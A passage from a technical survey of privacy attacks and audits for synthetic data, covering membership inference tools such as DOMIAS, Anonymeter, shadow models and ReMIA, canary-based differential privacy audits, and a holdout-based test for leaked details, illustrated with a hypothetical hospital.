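Van Breugel and colleagues tested the attack on a 35-column dataset of about 40,000 heart failure patients. They generated the synthetic data with TVAE, which learns to compress records and rebuild them. Among the fifth of candidates with the highest DOMIAS scores, 86% were members, compared with 75% for the nearest-row attack and 74% for neighbour counting. Guessing would have given 50%. DOMIAS was especially successful against a minority of patients who took a particular type of blood pressure drug, while most of the older attacks did not reveal this group's greater risk. In further tests on Californian housing data,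 most of the improvement came from dividing by the reference density rather than from replacing the kernel estimate with a neural network.

The denominator in DOMIAS is least reliable for rare patients, who are the people most at risk. The score of the man with four heart attacks depends on a single reference record, so a second such man at the other hospital would have halved it. Kernel estimates reduce this effect but don't remove it. Density estimates also get worse as the number of columns grows. With large training sets, every attack that van Breugel and colleagues tried fell to an AUC of nearly 0.5.

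The reference data should also come from the same population as the training data. In one test, all the training patients had diabetes, and the researchers gradually added people without it to the reference data. The attack weakened as they did so, but slightly mismatched data still worked better than none. Knowing only the mean and standard deviation of one column also made the attack stronger than using the synthetic density alone.

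An assessor who wants to measure the worst case should therefore give the attack well-matched reference data. The hospital could use 1,500 of its 3,000 holdout patients as reference data and the other 1,500 as non-members.

### Guessing facts with Anonymeter

An attacker may want to know more than membership. Giomi and colleagues built Anonymeter, an open-source tool, to measure the three risks named in European guidance. It uses the synthetic table to make many guesses about real people and counts how many are right.

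- For singling out, it looks for combinations of values that occur in exactly one synthetic row and guesses that exactly one real person fits them.
- For linkability, it splits a person's record into two parts, such as the columns a pharmacy holds and those an insurer holds. It finds the synthetic rows closest to each part and guesses that the parts belong together if the same row appears in both lists.
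- For inference, it finds the synthetic row closest to the facts the attacker already knows and copies the missing value from it.

Anonymeter's linkability attack is narrower than the legal concept of linkability. It tests only whether records can be linked to one individual, while the official definition, as Plasencia Palacios and colleagues quote it, also covers linking two records to the same group of people.

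Some of these guesses would be right about anyone, so Anonymeter repeats the attack on a control set of people whom the generator never saw and calculates

R = (r_train − r_control) / (1 − r_control),

where r is the attack's success rate on each group. The numerator is the extra success on people in the training set. The denominator is the most extra success possible, so an attack that is always right about them gets R = 1.

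The success rates are themselves uncertain. Plasencia Palacios, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Learning-Based privacy metrics in Tabular Synthetic Datasets*, give the formula for the Wilson interval that Anonymeter uses. If N_S of N_A guesses are right, the estimate and its margin of error are

r = (N_S + z²/2) / (N_A + z²)

δ = z / (N_A + z²) × √(N_S(N_A − N_S)/N_A + z²/4),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose the tool guesses how many heart attacks 1,000 training patients and 1,000 control patients have had.

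| Group | Guesses | Right | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 1,000 | 300 | 30.1% ± 2.8 points |
| Control patients | 1,000 | 250 | 25.1% ± 2.7 points |

The risk is R = (0.3008 − 0.2510) / (1 − 0.2510), or about 6.6%. This means that of the guesses general knowledge would have got wrong, the attack got about one in fifteen right because the person was in the training set. Combining the two margins by the standard rule for independent errors gives 6.6% ± 5.0 points, so the true value probably lies between about 2% and 12%. If each group had only 200 guesses, with the same proportions right, the margin would be about 11 points and the assessor could not rule out a risk of zero.

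The attacker in Anonymeter needs no reference data, but the assessor needs a control set from the same random split. R is an average, so it can hide a severe risk to a few people. It also depends on which columns the attacker knows and which one he wants to learn. Plasencia Palacios, Saccani and colleagues tried several settings and reported the highest R, which is cautious but can select a setting whose R was high by chance.

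### Which attack works best

No single attack is the most successful in every case. The largest comparisons come from a group at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks on the output of nine generators trained on 48 public datasets, training each generator five times. They used 80% of each dataset for training and split the rest equally into reference data and non-members. For each synthetic table, they kept the result of the most successful attack. The table below gives the averages of these results and the share of records that are closer to the training data under the DCR measure.

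| Generator | AUC of best attack | Members found at 10% false positives | DCR share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer (language model) | 0.594 | 22.4% | 0.774 |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 0.569 | 18.6% | 0.758 |
| ARF (random forests) | 0.564 | 17.5% | 0.765 |
| TVAE (autoencoder) | 0.551 | 16.6% | 0.758 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 0.548 | 15.6% | 0.752 |
| ADS-GAN (adversarial) | 0.546 | 15.4% | 0.751 |
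| CTGAN (adversarial) | 0.544 | 15.4% | 0.752 |
| N-Flow (normalising flow) | 0.538 | 14.6% | 0.754 |
| PATEGAN (adversarial, ε = 1) | 0.536 | 14.8% | 0.742 |

RealTabFormer and TabSyn usually produced the most realistic data and also leaked the most. The full set of attacks took about three minutes per table.

These AUCs are somewhat too high, because the best of ten attacks will usually beat 0.5 by luck. A dataset of 1,000 rows leaves 800 members and only 100 non-members, so the AUC of a useless attack has a standard error of about 0.03. The best of ten independent useless attacks would then average almost 0.55. The inflation is smaller in practice, because the attacks overlap and many of the datasets are larger. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the same calculation gives 0.52. PATEGAN's 0.536 may therefore reflect little real leakage. The differences between generators are more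 trustworthy, since taking the best of ten attacks inflates the AUC for every generator. Luck may also explain part of the finding that small training sets leak more, because small datasets have fewer non-members.

Ward and colleagues also report that PATEGAN can fail despite its privacy guarantee. On the ten datasets where attacks did best, the attacks identified an average of 19% of members with no false positives at ε = 1. Under that guarantee, an attack that identifies 19% of members should wrongly flag at least 7% of non-members. Either the program did not provide the guaranteed protection, or there were too few non-members to measure the false positive rate accurately. Choosing these datasets after seeing the results makes the second explanation more plausible.

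Across all the synthetic tables, the correlation between the best attack's AUC and the DCR share was only 0.225, and Ward and colleagues recommend replacing the share with attacks. The two measures agree more closely when averaged for each generator. RealTabFormer is highest on both, PATEGAN is lowest on both, and the order in between is similar. The DCR share varied much more between datasets than between generators, which would weaken the overall correlation even if the share ranked generators fairly well. The share may be adequate for comparing generators over many datasets, but it is not much use for judging a single release.

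If no attack is always best, an attacker could combine several. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* tests this with eight attacks on 2,565 synthetic tables from 57 datasets. The most successful attack, which compares how many synthetic and reference records are among a candidate's nearest neighbours, had the highest AUC on only 16.2% of the tables. For one generator, pairs of attacks often classified 20–40% of the candidates differently. The researchers then combined the attacks using the average of their scores, a weighted average and a majority vote.

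The vote and the weighted average had an average rank of 3.7 among the eleven methods, compared with 5.5 for the best single attack. The weighted average had an unfair advantage because its weights came from results on the same tables, but the vote did as well without them. The combinations were consistently good but seldom the best. The vote came first on 9% of the tables, compared with 12% for the nearest-row attack. A combination fixed in advance also helps an assessor because it counts as one attack, so its AUC isn't inflated by picking whichever of ten attacks happened to score highest.

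The rankings of individual attacks vary between these studies, even though the studies are large. One attack, Gen-LRA, adds the candidate to the reference data and measures how much better the enlarged set explains the nearby synthetic rows. It came first most often in *Synth-MIA*. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models* (Ward, 2026), it won more than twice as often as any other attack on 1,525 synthetic tables. But it ranked only fifth of the eight single attacks in the ensemble study. The same group invented Gen-LRA and ran all three comparisons, so the differences probably come from the choice of datasets, generators and settings.

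Fantino and colleagues, at the Polytechnic University of Turin, ran four attacks (nearest row, neighbour count, kernel density and DOMIAS) on 30 random splits of each dataset and reached yet another ranking. The attacks reached an AUC of 0.8 against Mixup but stayed below 0.6 against the other three generators. The nearest-row attack did best in most cases, and the researchers conclude that newer attacks are not necessarily stronger.

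Their version of DOMIAS had a serious handicap, however. Its reference data were a leaked 10% of the training set, kept separate from the candidates, rather than independent records. On the smallest dataset, with 1,000 rows, DOMIAS therefore had only 80 records to estimate a density over 21 columns. Increasing the share to 30% hardly helped, but that is still only 240 records. The study is good evidence that the nearest-row attack is the better choice when reference data are scarce, but it does not show how DOMIAS would perform with thousands of reference records.

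### Turning distances into probabilities

A distance of 0.25 doesn't tell a hospital how likely it is that a patient was in the training set. Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, convert it into a probability. They measure the distance d from each real record to its nearest synthetic row, then estimate one density curve for the distances of members and another for those of non-members. If both groups are equally large,

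P(member | d) = k_member(d) / (k_member(d) + k_non-member(d)).

If the members' curve has a height of 3 at 0.25 and the non-members' curve has a height of 1, the probability is 75%. The curves describe only one number per person, so the method avoids the difficult task of estimating densities over many columns. It is also fast. Computing the distances took 30 to 90 minutes for datasets with hundreds of thousands of records, and the rest took seconds or minutes.

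In the first version, the assessor learns the curves from records whose membership she knows and tests them on others. A real attacker has no labels, so in the second version he treats all records whose distance is below some threshold as members. The resulting probability falls steadily as the distance grows, so this version ranks people in the same order as the plain nearest-row attack and has the same AUC. On MIMIC-IV, a set of American hospital records, its F1 score approached 0.67 at best. F1 combines the share of flagged people who are members with the share of members found. Calling everyone a member also scores 0.67 when half of the candidates are members.

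The assessor's version scored very high in some of the tests, which covered four datasets and six generators. It correctly identified membership for 97.5% of Texas hospital records when the generator was a Bayesian network and for 84% when it was CTGAN. These figures are hard to reconcile with the other studies, in which CTGAN leaked little and large training sets protected people. Here, CTGAN was trained on more than 400,000 records. Pathak and colleagues say they split each dataset in half but do not say whether the split was random. If the file was sorted by hospital or date, the two halves would contain different kinds of patient, and the method would detect that difference even without any leak.

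Attacks on British census data reportedly identified at least 10% of members at a false positive rate of one in a million. The test contained only about 85,000 non-members, so the lowest nonzero rate it could measure was about one in 85,000. The probabilities are a useful way to present an attack's result, but these experiments do not show that the attack itself is stronger.

### Leaks that column distances miss

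All of these attacks compare records column by column, which can fail when a language model generates the table, because the model writes each row as text and may memorise strings of digits. Suppose a patient's bill was $48,213 and a synthetic row contains $98,213. Four of the five digits are the same, but the amounts are $50,000 apart, so they look unrelated when compared by numerical distance.

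Ward describes LevAtt, an attack that writes every record as text and finds the synthetic row that is the fewest single-character changes away from the record being tested. The attack requires no reference data. Against some language-model generators, it separated members from non-members almost perfectly where column-based attacks detected nothing. It found no leak from CTGAN or TVAE, which do not generate text.

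## Attacks that run the generator without looking inside it

An attacker who can run the generator can leave a particular patient out of its input, produce a new synthetic table, and compare it with the one they already have. An attacker who has only the synthetic table has to infer what the new one would have looked like.

### Shadow models

Suppose the attacker wants to know whether the 65-year-old man with four heart attacks was in the hospital's training set. He knows the man's full record, has real records of similar patients and can run the same software as the hospital. The usual attack has five steps:

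1. He draws many datasets from the reference data, each the size of the hospital's training set. He puts the man's record in half of them and a random patient's record in the other half.
2. He trains a copy of the generator on each dataset and samples a synthetic table from it.
3. He reduces each synthetic table to a list of numbers, called features.
4. He trains a classifier to tell from the features whether the man was in the dataset behind the table. He built the datasets himself, so he knows the right answers.
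5. He computes the same features for the hospital's released table and applies the classifier.

The classifier works for only one patient. To attack someone else, he has to repeat the first four steps with that person's record.

Stadler and colleagues adapted this method from attacks on machine learning classifiers. They trained each generator on 1,000 records and gave the attacker 10,000 reference records, ten shadow models, and several synthetic tables from each model. A table has thousands of cells, too many for a classifier to learn from directly with so few examples, so they tried three sets of features: summary statistics for each column, a histogram of each column, and the correlations between pairs of columns.

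The choice of features made a large difference. On Adult, with IndHist as the generator, an attacker using summary statistics had an advantage of at most 0.36 against any of the five outliers. With correlations, the highest advantage rose above 0.68, and a different person was the most exposed. This is surprising because IndHist draws each column separately and isn't designed to preserve correlations. Stadler and colleagues conclude that a data owner cannot predict which features will expose someone.

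TAPAS, the toolbox by Houssiau and colleagues, builds the features around the target. Each feature is the share of synthetic rows that match his record t on a random subset S of the columns:

Q_S(D) = (number of rows x in D with x_s = t_s for every column s in S) / |D|.

One feature might count men aged 65, and another patients in postcode 30305 with four heart attacks. The man's record adds one to every such count in the training set, so many of the counts may be slightly higher in the synthetic data even if the generator never copies his row. The classifier learns to combine these small changes. Houssiau and colleagues tested the features on MST, a differentially private generator, with census datasets of 500 records. The attack reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the attack of Stadler and colleagues.

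### Replacing the reference data

Few outsiders have thousands of real records that resemble the hospital's. *Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) replaces these with synthetic records. An attacker who can query the hospital's generator builds the shadow datasets from extra rows drawn from it. If he has only the released table, he first trains his own copy of the generator on that table, then draws the rows from the copy.

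The researchers attacked the ten most isolated records in each of two census datasets, using two generators and training sets of 1,000 records. They ran one attack with the TAPAS counting features and another with a neural network that takes the synthetic dataset directly as input. The table gives the average accuracy; guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the attacker's similar records | Counting features | Neural network |
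|---|---|---|
| Real reference data | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| 20,000 rows from the hospital's generator | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| The released table alone | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| Rows from a generator that never saw the target | 85.8% | 81.2% |

The counting attack lost about 14 points without the real data. Guépin and colleagues attribute much of the loss to double counting. If the man was in the training set, the synthetic rows already contain traces of him. The shadow datasets meant to exclude him then contain those traces too, so the classifier has a smaller difference to learn from.

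The last row of the table comes from an experiment that removes this problem artificially. No real attacker could run this experiment, because it requires a second generator trained on the hospital's data without the man. But the result suggests that synthetic rows can represent the population well enough, and that a better attack might recover some of the lost accuracy. The researchers propose deleting the synthetic rows closest to the target, but did not test this.

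Evaluating the attack also takes much more computation without reference data. With real reference data, an assessor trains one set of shadow models per target and reuses the classifier on every test table. Without it, the assessor has to train new shadow models for each test table. With 2,000 shadow datasets and 100 test tables, that means 200,000 generator runs per target instead of 2,100. A real attacker has only one table to attack and so needs about 2,000 runs.

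### Planting canaries

The target can be an invented record instead of a real patient's. An assessor plants this record, called a canary, in the training data and tests whether anyone can detect it in the output. Haney and colleagues point out that a canary can resemble an average patient, a member of a minority or the most exposed person the assessor can devise.

In a traditional audit, the assessor runs the generator hundreds of times, with the canary in half of the runs, and records how often an attack says "member". Rearranging the limit that ε-differential privacy places on the true positive rate gives a lower bound on ε:

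ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate).

Suppose the attack outputs "member" in 100 of 500 runs with the canary and in 10 of 500 runs without it. The ratio is 10, so the estimated lower bound on ε is ln 10, or about 2.3. Allowing for chance with Wilson intervals reduces the bound to about 1.5 at 95% confidence, which would still contradict a vendor's promise of ε = 1.

However, a low bound on ε does not confirm the privacy guarantee. Houssiau and colleagues used 2,500 test tables to audit MST with a guarantee of ε = 10, and estimated an effective ε between 0.86 and 1.39. They could not tell whether the mathematical guarantee was looser than necessary, the datasets were not the worst case, or the attack was too weak.

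Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced the cost to a single run by planting many canaries at once. The hospital's assessor could apply their method like this:

1. She invents 1,000 patients and flips a fair coin for each. On heads she adds the patient to the training data, and on tails she leaves the patient out.
2. She runs the generator once.
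3. She scores every canary with a membership attack, such as the distance to the nearest synthetic row.
4. She guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest.
5. She counts the correct guesses.

If the generator satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

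which is 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2. All the canaries go through the same run, so the guesses are not independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the assessor can still treat this probability as if it applied to independent guesses, because she chose the canaries with independent coin flips. If she gets 75 of 100 guesses right, ε is at least 0.7 with 95% confidence. If she gets 750 of 1,000 right, the bound rises to 0.98.

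The number of guesses limits how large a leak an attack can demonstrate. Getting 100 guesses right out of 100 shows only that ε is at least 3.5, even if the generator published its entire training set.

Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier with a proven limit of ε = 4 and obtained a lower bound of 1.8. They had access to the intermediate steps of training, which an assessor who can only run the generator would not have. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%. A hospital would still probably want to run the audit separately from the release, so that the canaries, about 500 fictional patients, don't influence the published table.

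### Leaks that a single run can miss

The one-run method should rarely overstate ε, but it may understate it badly. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) identifies three reasons for the understatement and illustrates each with a simple algorithm that has no differential privacy.

- **Few exposed records.** "Name and Shame" picks one input record at random and publishes it. An assessor with 1,000 canaries learns about one of them at most and has to guess blindly about the others.
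- **Rare failures.** "All or Nothing" publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, a single run will reveal nothing 99% of the time.
- **Interference.** The XOR algorithm takes a list of zeros and ones and reports only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the last from the answer. The assessor flipped a coin for every entry, and the answer doesn't help her guess any of them.

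A traditional audit can find the true ε of any of these algorithms given enough runs, because it compares two datasets that differ in a single known record. The one-run method gets close to the true ε only if the output strongly exposes many canaries.

Interference is the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy, which adds noise to each update of the network's parameters. Keinan and colleagues simulated an audit of DP-SGD with ε = 2 and canaries that each affected one of 1,000 parameters. With one canary per parameter, the average bound was only 0.49. Eight canaries per parameter raised it to 0.62, because the assessor had more chances to make a confident guess, but adding many more lowered the bound. Canaries in a synthetic table could interfere similarly, for example if several invented patients shared the same rare diagnosis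 and all raised the same count.

Keinan and colleagues propose telling the assessor, after each guess, whether that canary was in the training data, so that she can subtract its effect before guessing the next one. In a simplified test with a single training step, the bound from this adaptive version kept improving as they added canaries, while the bound from the ordinary version fell once there were more than five canaries per parameter.

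*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that one run is enough only if there are many canaries and the algorithm draws at least as many independent noise values as there are canaries. An algorithm that publishes a single noisy total doesn't meet both conditions, however many canaries the assessor plants.

Newer methods get closer to the true ε, but the improvement may depend on looking inside the generator. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses each canary's exact score instead of reducing it to a guess of "in" or "out". For an image classifier with a theoretical ε of 8, it obtained a bound of about 6.7, compared with 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier one-run methods. However, the auditor has to see the noisy update at every training step, which isn't possible with a sealed product. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) also reports tight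 bounds, for a broader class of privacy guarantees. No method can detect a rare failure if it doesn't occur in the audited run.

### Canaries in synthetic text

Canaries also work when the generator is a language model that writes synthetic text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on film reviews or news articles, then used it to write a synthetic dataset of the same size. They included each of 1,000 canaries in the training data with probability one half, at first using 12 copies of each one included.

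Their most successful attack counts how often each pair of neighbouring words occurs in the synthetic text. From these counts, the attacker calculates a probability α for the canary's wording, which should be higher if the canary was in the training data. Some wordings are common anyway, so he also fine-tunes four reference models, each with about half of the canaries, and makes the same calculation on their output:

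score = α from the released text / average α from the reference models' texts.

The attack therefore combines canaries with a few shadow models and takes five generator runs in all. It reached an AUC of 0.74 with ordinary reviews as canaries and 0.68 with ordinary articles. An attacker who could also query the fine-tuned model for probabilities reached 0.91 on reviews and 0.99 on articles. In another test, the researchers had to plant 16 copies of a canary before the synthetic text revealed as much as the model itself did with one or two copies.

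The synthetic text leaked whether a text was in the training data without copying long passages from it. In one test with 50-word canaries, an average of 29.6 word pairs from each canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data, compared with 28.0 when it wasn't. Most of the canaries' four-word sequences never appeared in either case. A search for copied sentences would therefore miss the leak, which shows up as small shifts in the frequency of word pairs.

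Auditors of language models usually plant strange text, such as random words, in the training data because models memorise it well. Meeus and colleagues found that these canaries work badly when the attacker sees only synthetic text. As they made the canaries stranger, the attack on the model improved, but the attack on its output fell towards an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. A model prompted for an ordinary film review rarely writes random words, even if it has memorised some.

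They therefore designed canaries with an ordinary beginning and a strange ending, so that a normal prompt could lead the model to generate the memorised part. The table compares these with other canaries that were equally predictable overall.

| Canary | AUC, film reviews | AUC, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely artificial | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary beginning, strange ending (best length) | 0.76 | 0.72 |
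| Entirely ordinary | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The mixed canaries' advantage over entirely ordinary text is small for a test with about 500 members and 500 non-members, especially since the researchers tried several lengths. At a false positive rate of 1%, they were not the best on either dataset. The evidence against very strange canaries is much stronger, and an assessor who uses them could easily conclude that leaky synthetic text is safe.

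### ReMIA: two training sets instead of one

In May 2026, Scassola and colleagues proposed ReMIA, short for relative membership inference attack, as a cheaper substitute for shadow models. The attacker has to decide which of two training sets a patient was in. The hospital could carry it out like this:

1. It randomly divides its 12,000 patients into groups A, B and C, with 4,000 in each.
2. It runs the generator once on A and C together and once on B and C together, which produces two synthetic tables.
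3. It trains a small neural network to tell which table a synthetic row came from. Training continues until the network has almost memorised the answers, with an AUC of 0.99 on the synthetic rows.
4. It applies the network to the real patients in A and B and calculates the AUC for telling the two groups apart.

Because the split is random, as with a holdout set, the network can beat guessing only by luck or if the synthetic tables contain traces of individual patients. The overfitting in the third step is deliberate, because the two tables differ mostly in accidental details, some of which come from particular patients.

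With the shared group C, the hospital can train on more of its data, 8,000 patients per run in this example. It can also leave C out and use two groups of 6,000, which matches the setup in the main experiments.

Scassola and colleagues tested ReMIA on 11 generators and three datasets, or 33 pairs, with training sets of 1,000 records. They usually ran four repetitions and counted a risk as detected if the score was above 0.5 in every one. Shadow models took so much computation that the team ran them on only seven of the generators, or 21 pairs. In each dataset, they attacked the most isolated record and one of median isolation.

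| Measure | Generator runs | Extra real data, relative to training set | Risk detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 1 | 1 times | 3 of 33 pairs |
| DOMIAS | 1 | 6 times | 22 of 33 pairs |
| ReMIA | 2 | 0.5 to 1 times | 24 of 33 pairs |
| Shadow models, median record | 1,200 | 20 to 74 times | 9 of 21 pairs |
| Shadow models, most isolated record | 1,200 | 20 to 74 times | 19 of 21 pairs |

ReMIA scored above 0.5 all four times for 24 of the 33 pairs, far more than the roughly two pairs expected if scores varied randomly around 0.5. Its score also rose as expected when the researchers replaced the generator with a program that copied a known share of the training records.

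The comparison with DCR is less convincing because it uses an insensitive version of the metric. This version measures how often a training record is closer to the synthetic table than to the holdout set. Unrealistic synthetic rows are far from every real record, which pushes the score far below 0.5 and can hide a leak. For example, TabDDPM scored 0.005 on Adult. The DCR share, which starts from the synthetic rows instead, should suffer much less from this problem.

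ReMIA is a poor guide to the risk for outliers. Across the 21 pairs, its rank correlation with the shadow attack was 0.64 for the median record but only 0.17 for the most isolated one. With so few pairs, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.55. But the two attacks can differ widely, as with CTGAN on Californian housing data, where ReMIA scored 0.51 and the shadow attack on the most isolated record reached an AUC of 0.87.

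All three authors work for Aindo, which sells a synthetic data generator, and they included that product in the study and reported its weaknesses. On Adult, its ReMIA score of 0.60 was the fourth highest of the 11 generators. On the Californian data, the attack on the most isolated record reached 0.88 against Aindo's product, the highest result for any generator there, although it comes from a single repetition. ReMIA scored the same product at only 0.52, so a vendor who reported ReMIA alone would leave out the most worrying result.

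ReMIA also sacrifices realism for efficiency, as Scassola and colleagues acknowledge. A real attacker would not have two synthetic tables made in this way. It also evaluates the generator on part of the hospital's data and doesn't test the table that the hospital intends to release.

### How well equipped the attacker should be

Shadow models generally provide the strongest attacks on tables. Haney and colleagues found that shadow models performed particularly well in their own tests, and in the ReMIA study they almost always gave the highest score when the target was an outlier. They also take by far the most computing time, about 865 of the 882 hours used in that study.

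The main objection to these attacks is that they require more than an attacker could plausibly have: thousands of similar records, the right software with the right settings, the target's complete record, and time for hundreds or thousands of runs. Guépin and colleagues take this objection seriously, partly because European data protection law considers only the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. Their attack doesn't need the similar records but keeps the other assumptions, and it achieved 62.8% accuracy on people chosen for being easy to detect.

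Some of the remaining assumptions are more realistic than they seem. Haney and colleagues note that organisations that regularly publish similar data give attackers a source of reference data. Houssiau and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker knows the generator as good security practice, since a release shouldn't be safe only because its software is secret. Where that assumption is too strong, TAPAS also lets the assessor model an attacker who knows the type of generator but is unsure of its settings.

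The more general reply is that an assessor wants a cautious estimate. The reference models in *The Canary's Echo* were trained on the same reviews or articles as the target model, apart from the canaries. Meeus and colleagues admit that a real attacker would rarely know so much, but consider that assumption appropriate for auditing the worst case. The assessor already has the data, and if a well-informed attacker fails, a less informed one using the same method is unlikely to succeed.

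This reply justifies using a strong attacker to look for leaks, but a successful attack doesn't show that an outsider could do the same. To find out, the assessor has to repeat the attack with only the information an outsider would have. A failed attack doesn't prove that the table is safe either, because even an attacker with generous access can miss leaks by choosing features or canaries poorly.

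An assessor who uses shadow models may also have to test something other than the actual release. The hospital trains its generator on 9,000 patients and has only 3,000 others, so it cannot build separate shadow datasets of the full size. It could use training sets of 1,000 patients, as most of these studies did, but generators tend to leak more when trained on fewer records. The result would probably overstate the risk from the full-sized table, and the hospital would not know by how much.

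## Telling leaks from coincidences with records held back

An assessor can test the actual release without shadow models or canaries if the hospital set some records aside at random before training. Anonymeter uses such records as a control group when judging guesses about people. The same comparison works for the simpler check of searching the synthetic data for details that belong to one real person. These searches are most useful when the generator writes text, such as synthetic discharge letters, because a letter can contain a patient's phone number or an account of their life.

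Without a control group, the results of a search for leaks are hard to interpret. In *Breaching Privacy in Real-World Synthetic Data*, Priyanshu and Maurya examined 1,034 synthetic financial texts that the vendor Gretel had produced with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 8. They found more than 100 possible names and more than 20 phone numbers, and matched several combinations of name, phone number and email address to real people. Gretel's generator had learned from company filings, but those filings are public, so the underlying language model may have learned these details earlier, and the matches alone can't establish where they came from.

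### Searching for details from both halves

Amin and colleagues, at Google, turn the search into a controlled experiment:

1. The data owner flips a coin for each record to decide whether it goes into the training set or the holdout set. The probability of "training" is p, which was 0.5 in their experiments.
2. The generator runs once, on the training set only.
3. The assessor lists the rare details in all the records, training and holdout together. In the main tests, a detail is rare if exactly one record contains it.
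4. She searches the synthetic data for every detail on the list and counts the matches from each half.

A match with a holdout record must be a phantom disclosure, because the generator wasn't trained on that record. A match with a training record could be a leak or a phantom, and the match alone isn't enough to tell which. But with an even split, phantoms are equally likely to come from either half, so the number of holdout matches is roughly the number of training matches that are coincidences.

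The audit covers three kinds of disclosure:

- **Personal identifiers.** A Google tool for detecting sensitive data picks out items such as phone numbers, bank details and identification numbers.
- **Copied strings.** The list contains every run of 11 to 20 consecutive words that occurs in only one record.
- **Preserved meaning.** A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the similarity between a record and the closest synthetic text. The assessor scores only the most unusual 5% of records, meaning those furthest on average from their ten nearest neighbours.

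The third kind detects leaks that a search for exact words would miss. One New York Times reader commented that FIFA would not take titles away from Colombian football clubs once owned by drug traffickers. The closest synthetic comment made the same argument in different words and named the same three clubs.

### Where phantoms come from

Some phantoms are luck, as when a generator produces a common name that a holdout patient happens to have. Others come from generalisation. If every employee's email address consists of a first name, a surname and the hospital's domain, a generator that has learned the format will produce the real addresses of people who were not in its training data.

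A language model may also have learned a detail during pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, rather than from the hospital's records. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) avoids this problem by planting invented drug names as secrets in freshly generated patient records, which existing models are unlikely to have been trained on. A random split makes this precaution unnecessary for telling leaks from phantoms, because anything learned in pretraining affects both halves equally.

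Phantom leaks are common outside text as well. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) describes tests with five face recognition systems, in which established methods reported leaks from photo collections that the generator was not trained on. The same tests found a real leak of identities in one of nine synthetic face datasets. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained on certain pieces of code with a reference model that was not. The reference model also reproduced many of them almost exactly, and only 0.5% were reproduced by the trained model alone.

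The choice of control affects what a low match rate shows. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit that generates face images for research on rare diseases, sets a similarity threshold that 1% of comparable real images exceed. On each of three recognition systems, at most 0.17% of its synthetic images exceeded that threshold. This is some evidence against gross copying, but unrealistic synthetic faces would also stay below the threshold because they resemble nobody. The Google audit avoids this weakness by comparing the same synthetic data with both halves, so poor realism reduces the matches on both sides.

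### The feature-match test

The feature-match test determines whether the training half has more matches than luck would explain. Suppose ℓ of the listed details appear in the synthetic data, and each of them occurs in k real records. For each record i, let d_i be the number of these details that it contains. The test statistic is the number of matches in the training half:

T = the sum of d_i over all records in the training set.

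Suppose the synthetic letters contain the phone number and email address of the 65-year-old man with four heart attacks, and the home address of one other patient, a woman. Then d_i is 2 for him, 1 for her and 0 for everyone else. If he was in the training set and she wasn't, T = 2.

The null hypothesis is that the generator learned nothing, so its output would have had the same distribution whatever records it received. In that case, the matches carry no information about the coin flips, and each matched record still has probability p of being in the training set. The expected value of T is therefore

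E[T] = p × ℓ × k.

T will rarely equal this exactly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random terms can stray from its average, gives

Pr(T − pℓk ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σd_i²).

To keep the risk of a false alarm at or below α, usually 5%, the assessor sets the right-hand side equal to α and solves for the margin:

t = √(½ × ln(1/α) × Σd_i²).

She rejects the null hypothesis if T is at least pℓk + t. Amin and colleagues report the result as a lower bound on the share of matches that come from training:

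p̂ = (T − t) / (ℓk).

If p̂ is greater than p, the test rejects.

Amin and colleagues argue that a generator can learn something useful without causing the test to reject the null hypothesis, because the test looks only at rare details. A generator that has learned what heart patients have in common, but nothing about particular patients, should produce the rare details of both halves about equally often.

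### A worked example: 763 identifiers

Finance is a dataset of about 56,000 fictitious financial documents containing invented personal details. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3, a small open language model, on half of the documents, held out the other half, and generated 100,000 synthetic documents. The output contained 763 identifiers that each occurred in exactly one original document, 492 from the training half and 271 from the held-out half.

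| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Training matches expected if nothing was learned | 763 × 0.5 = 381.5 |
| Margin for chance, from the reported bound | about 42 |
| Matches needed to reject | about 423 |
| Training matches observed | 492 |
| Observed share from training | 64.5% |
| Lower bound on that share, p̂ | 59.0% |

The lower bound is above 50%, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. If the generator had learned nothing, the chance of an excess this large would have been about one in a billion.

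The holdout half also gives an estimate of the number of leaks. If coincidence produced 271 matches there, it probably produced about 271 of the 492 in the training half too, which leaves about 221 as the estimated number of leaks. A search without a control group would suggest 492. The audit cannot identify which of the 492 matches are leaks.

Amin and colleagues point out that phantoms, data that only appear to leak, can still cause trouble after release. If a synthetic letter contains a real person's phone number, strangers can call it even if the generator produced the number by chance.

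### From excess matches to a bound on ε

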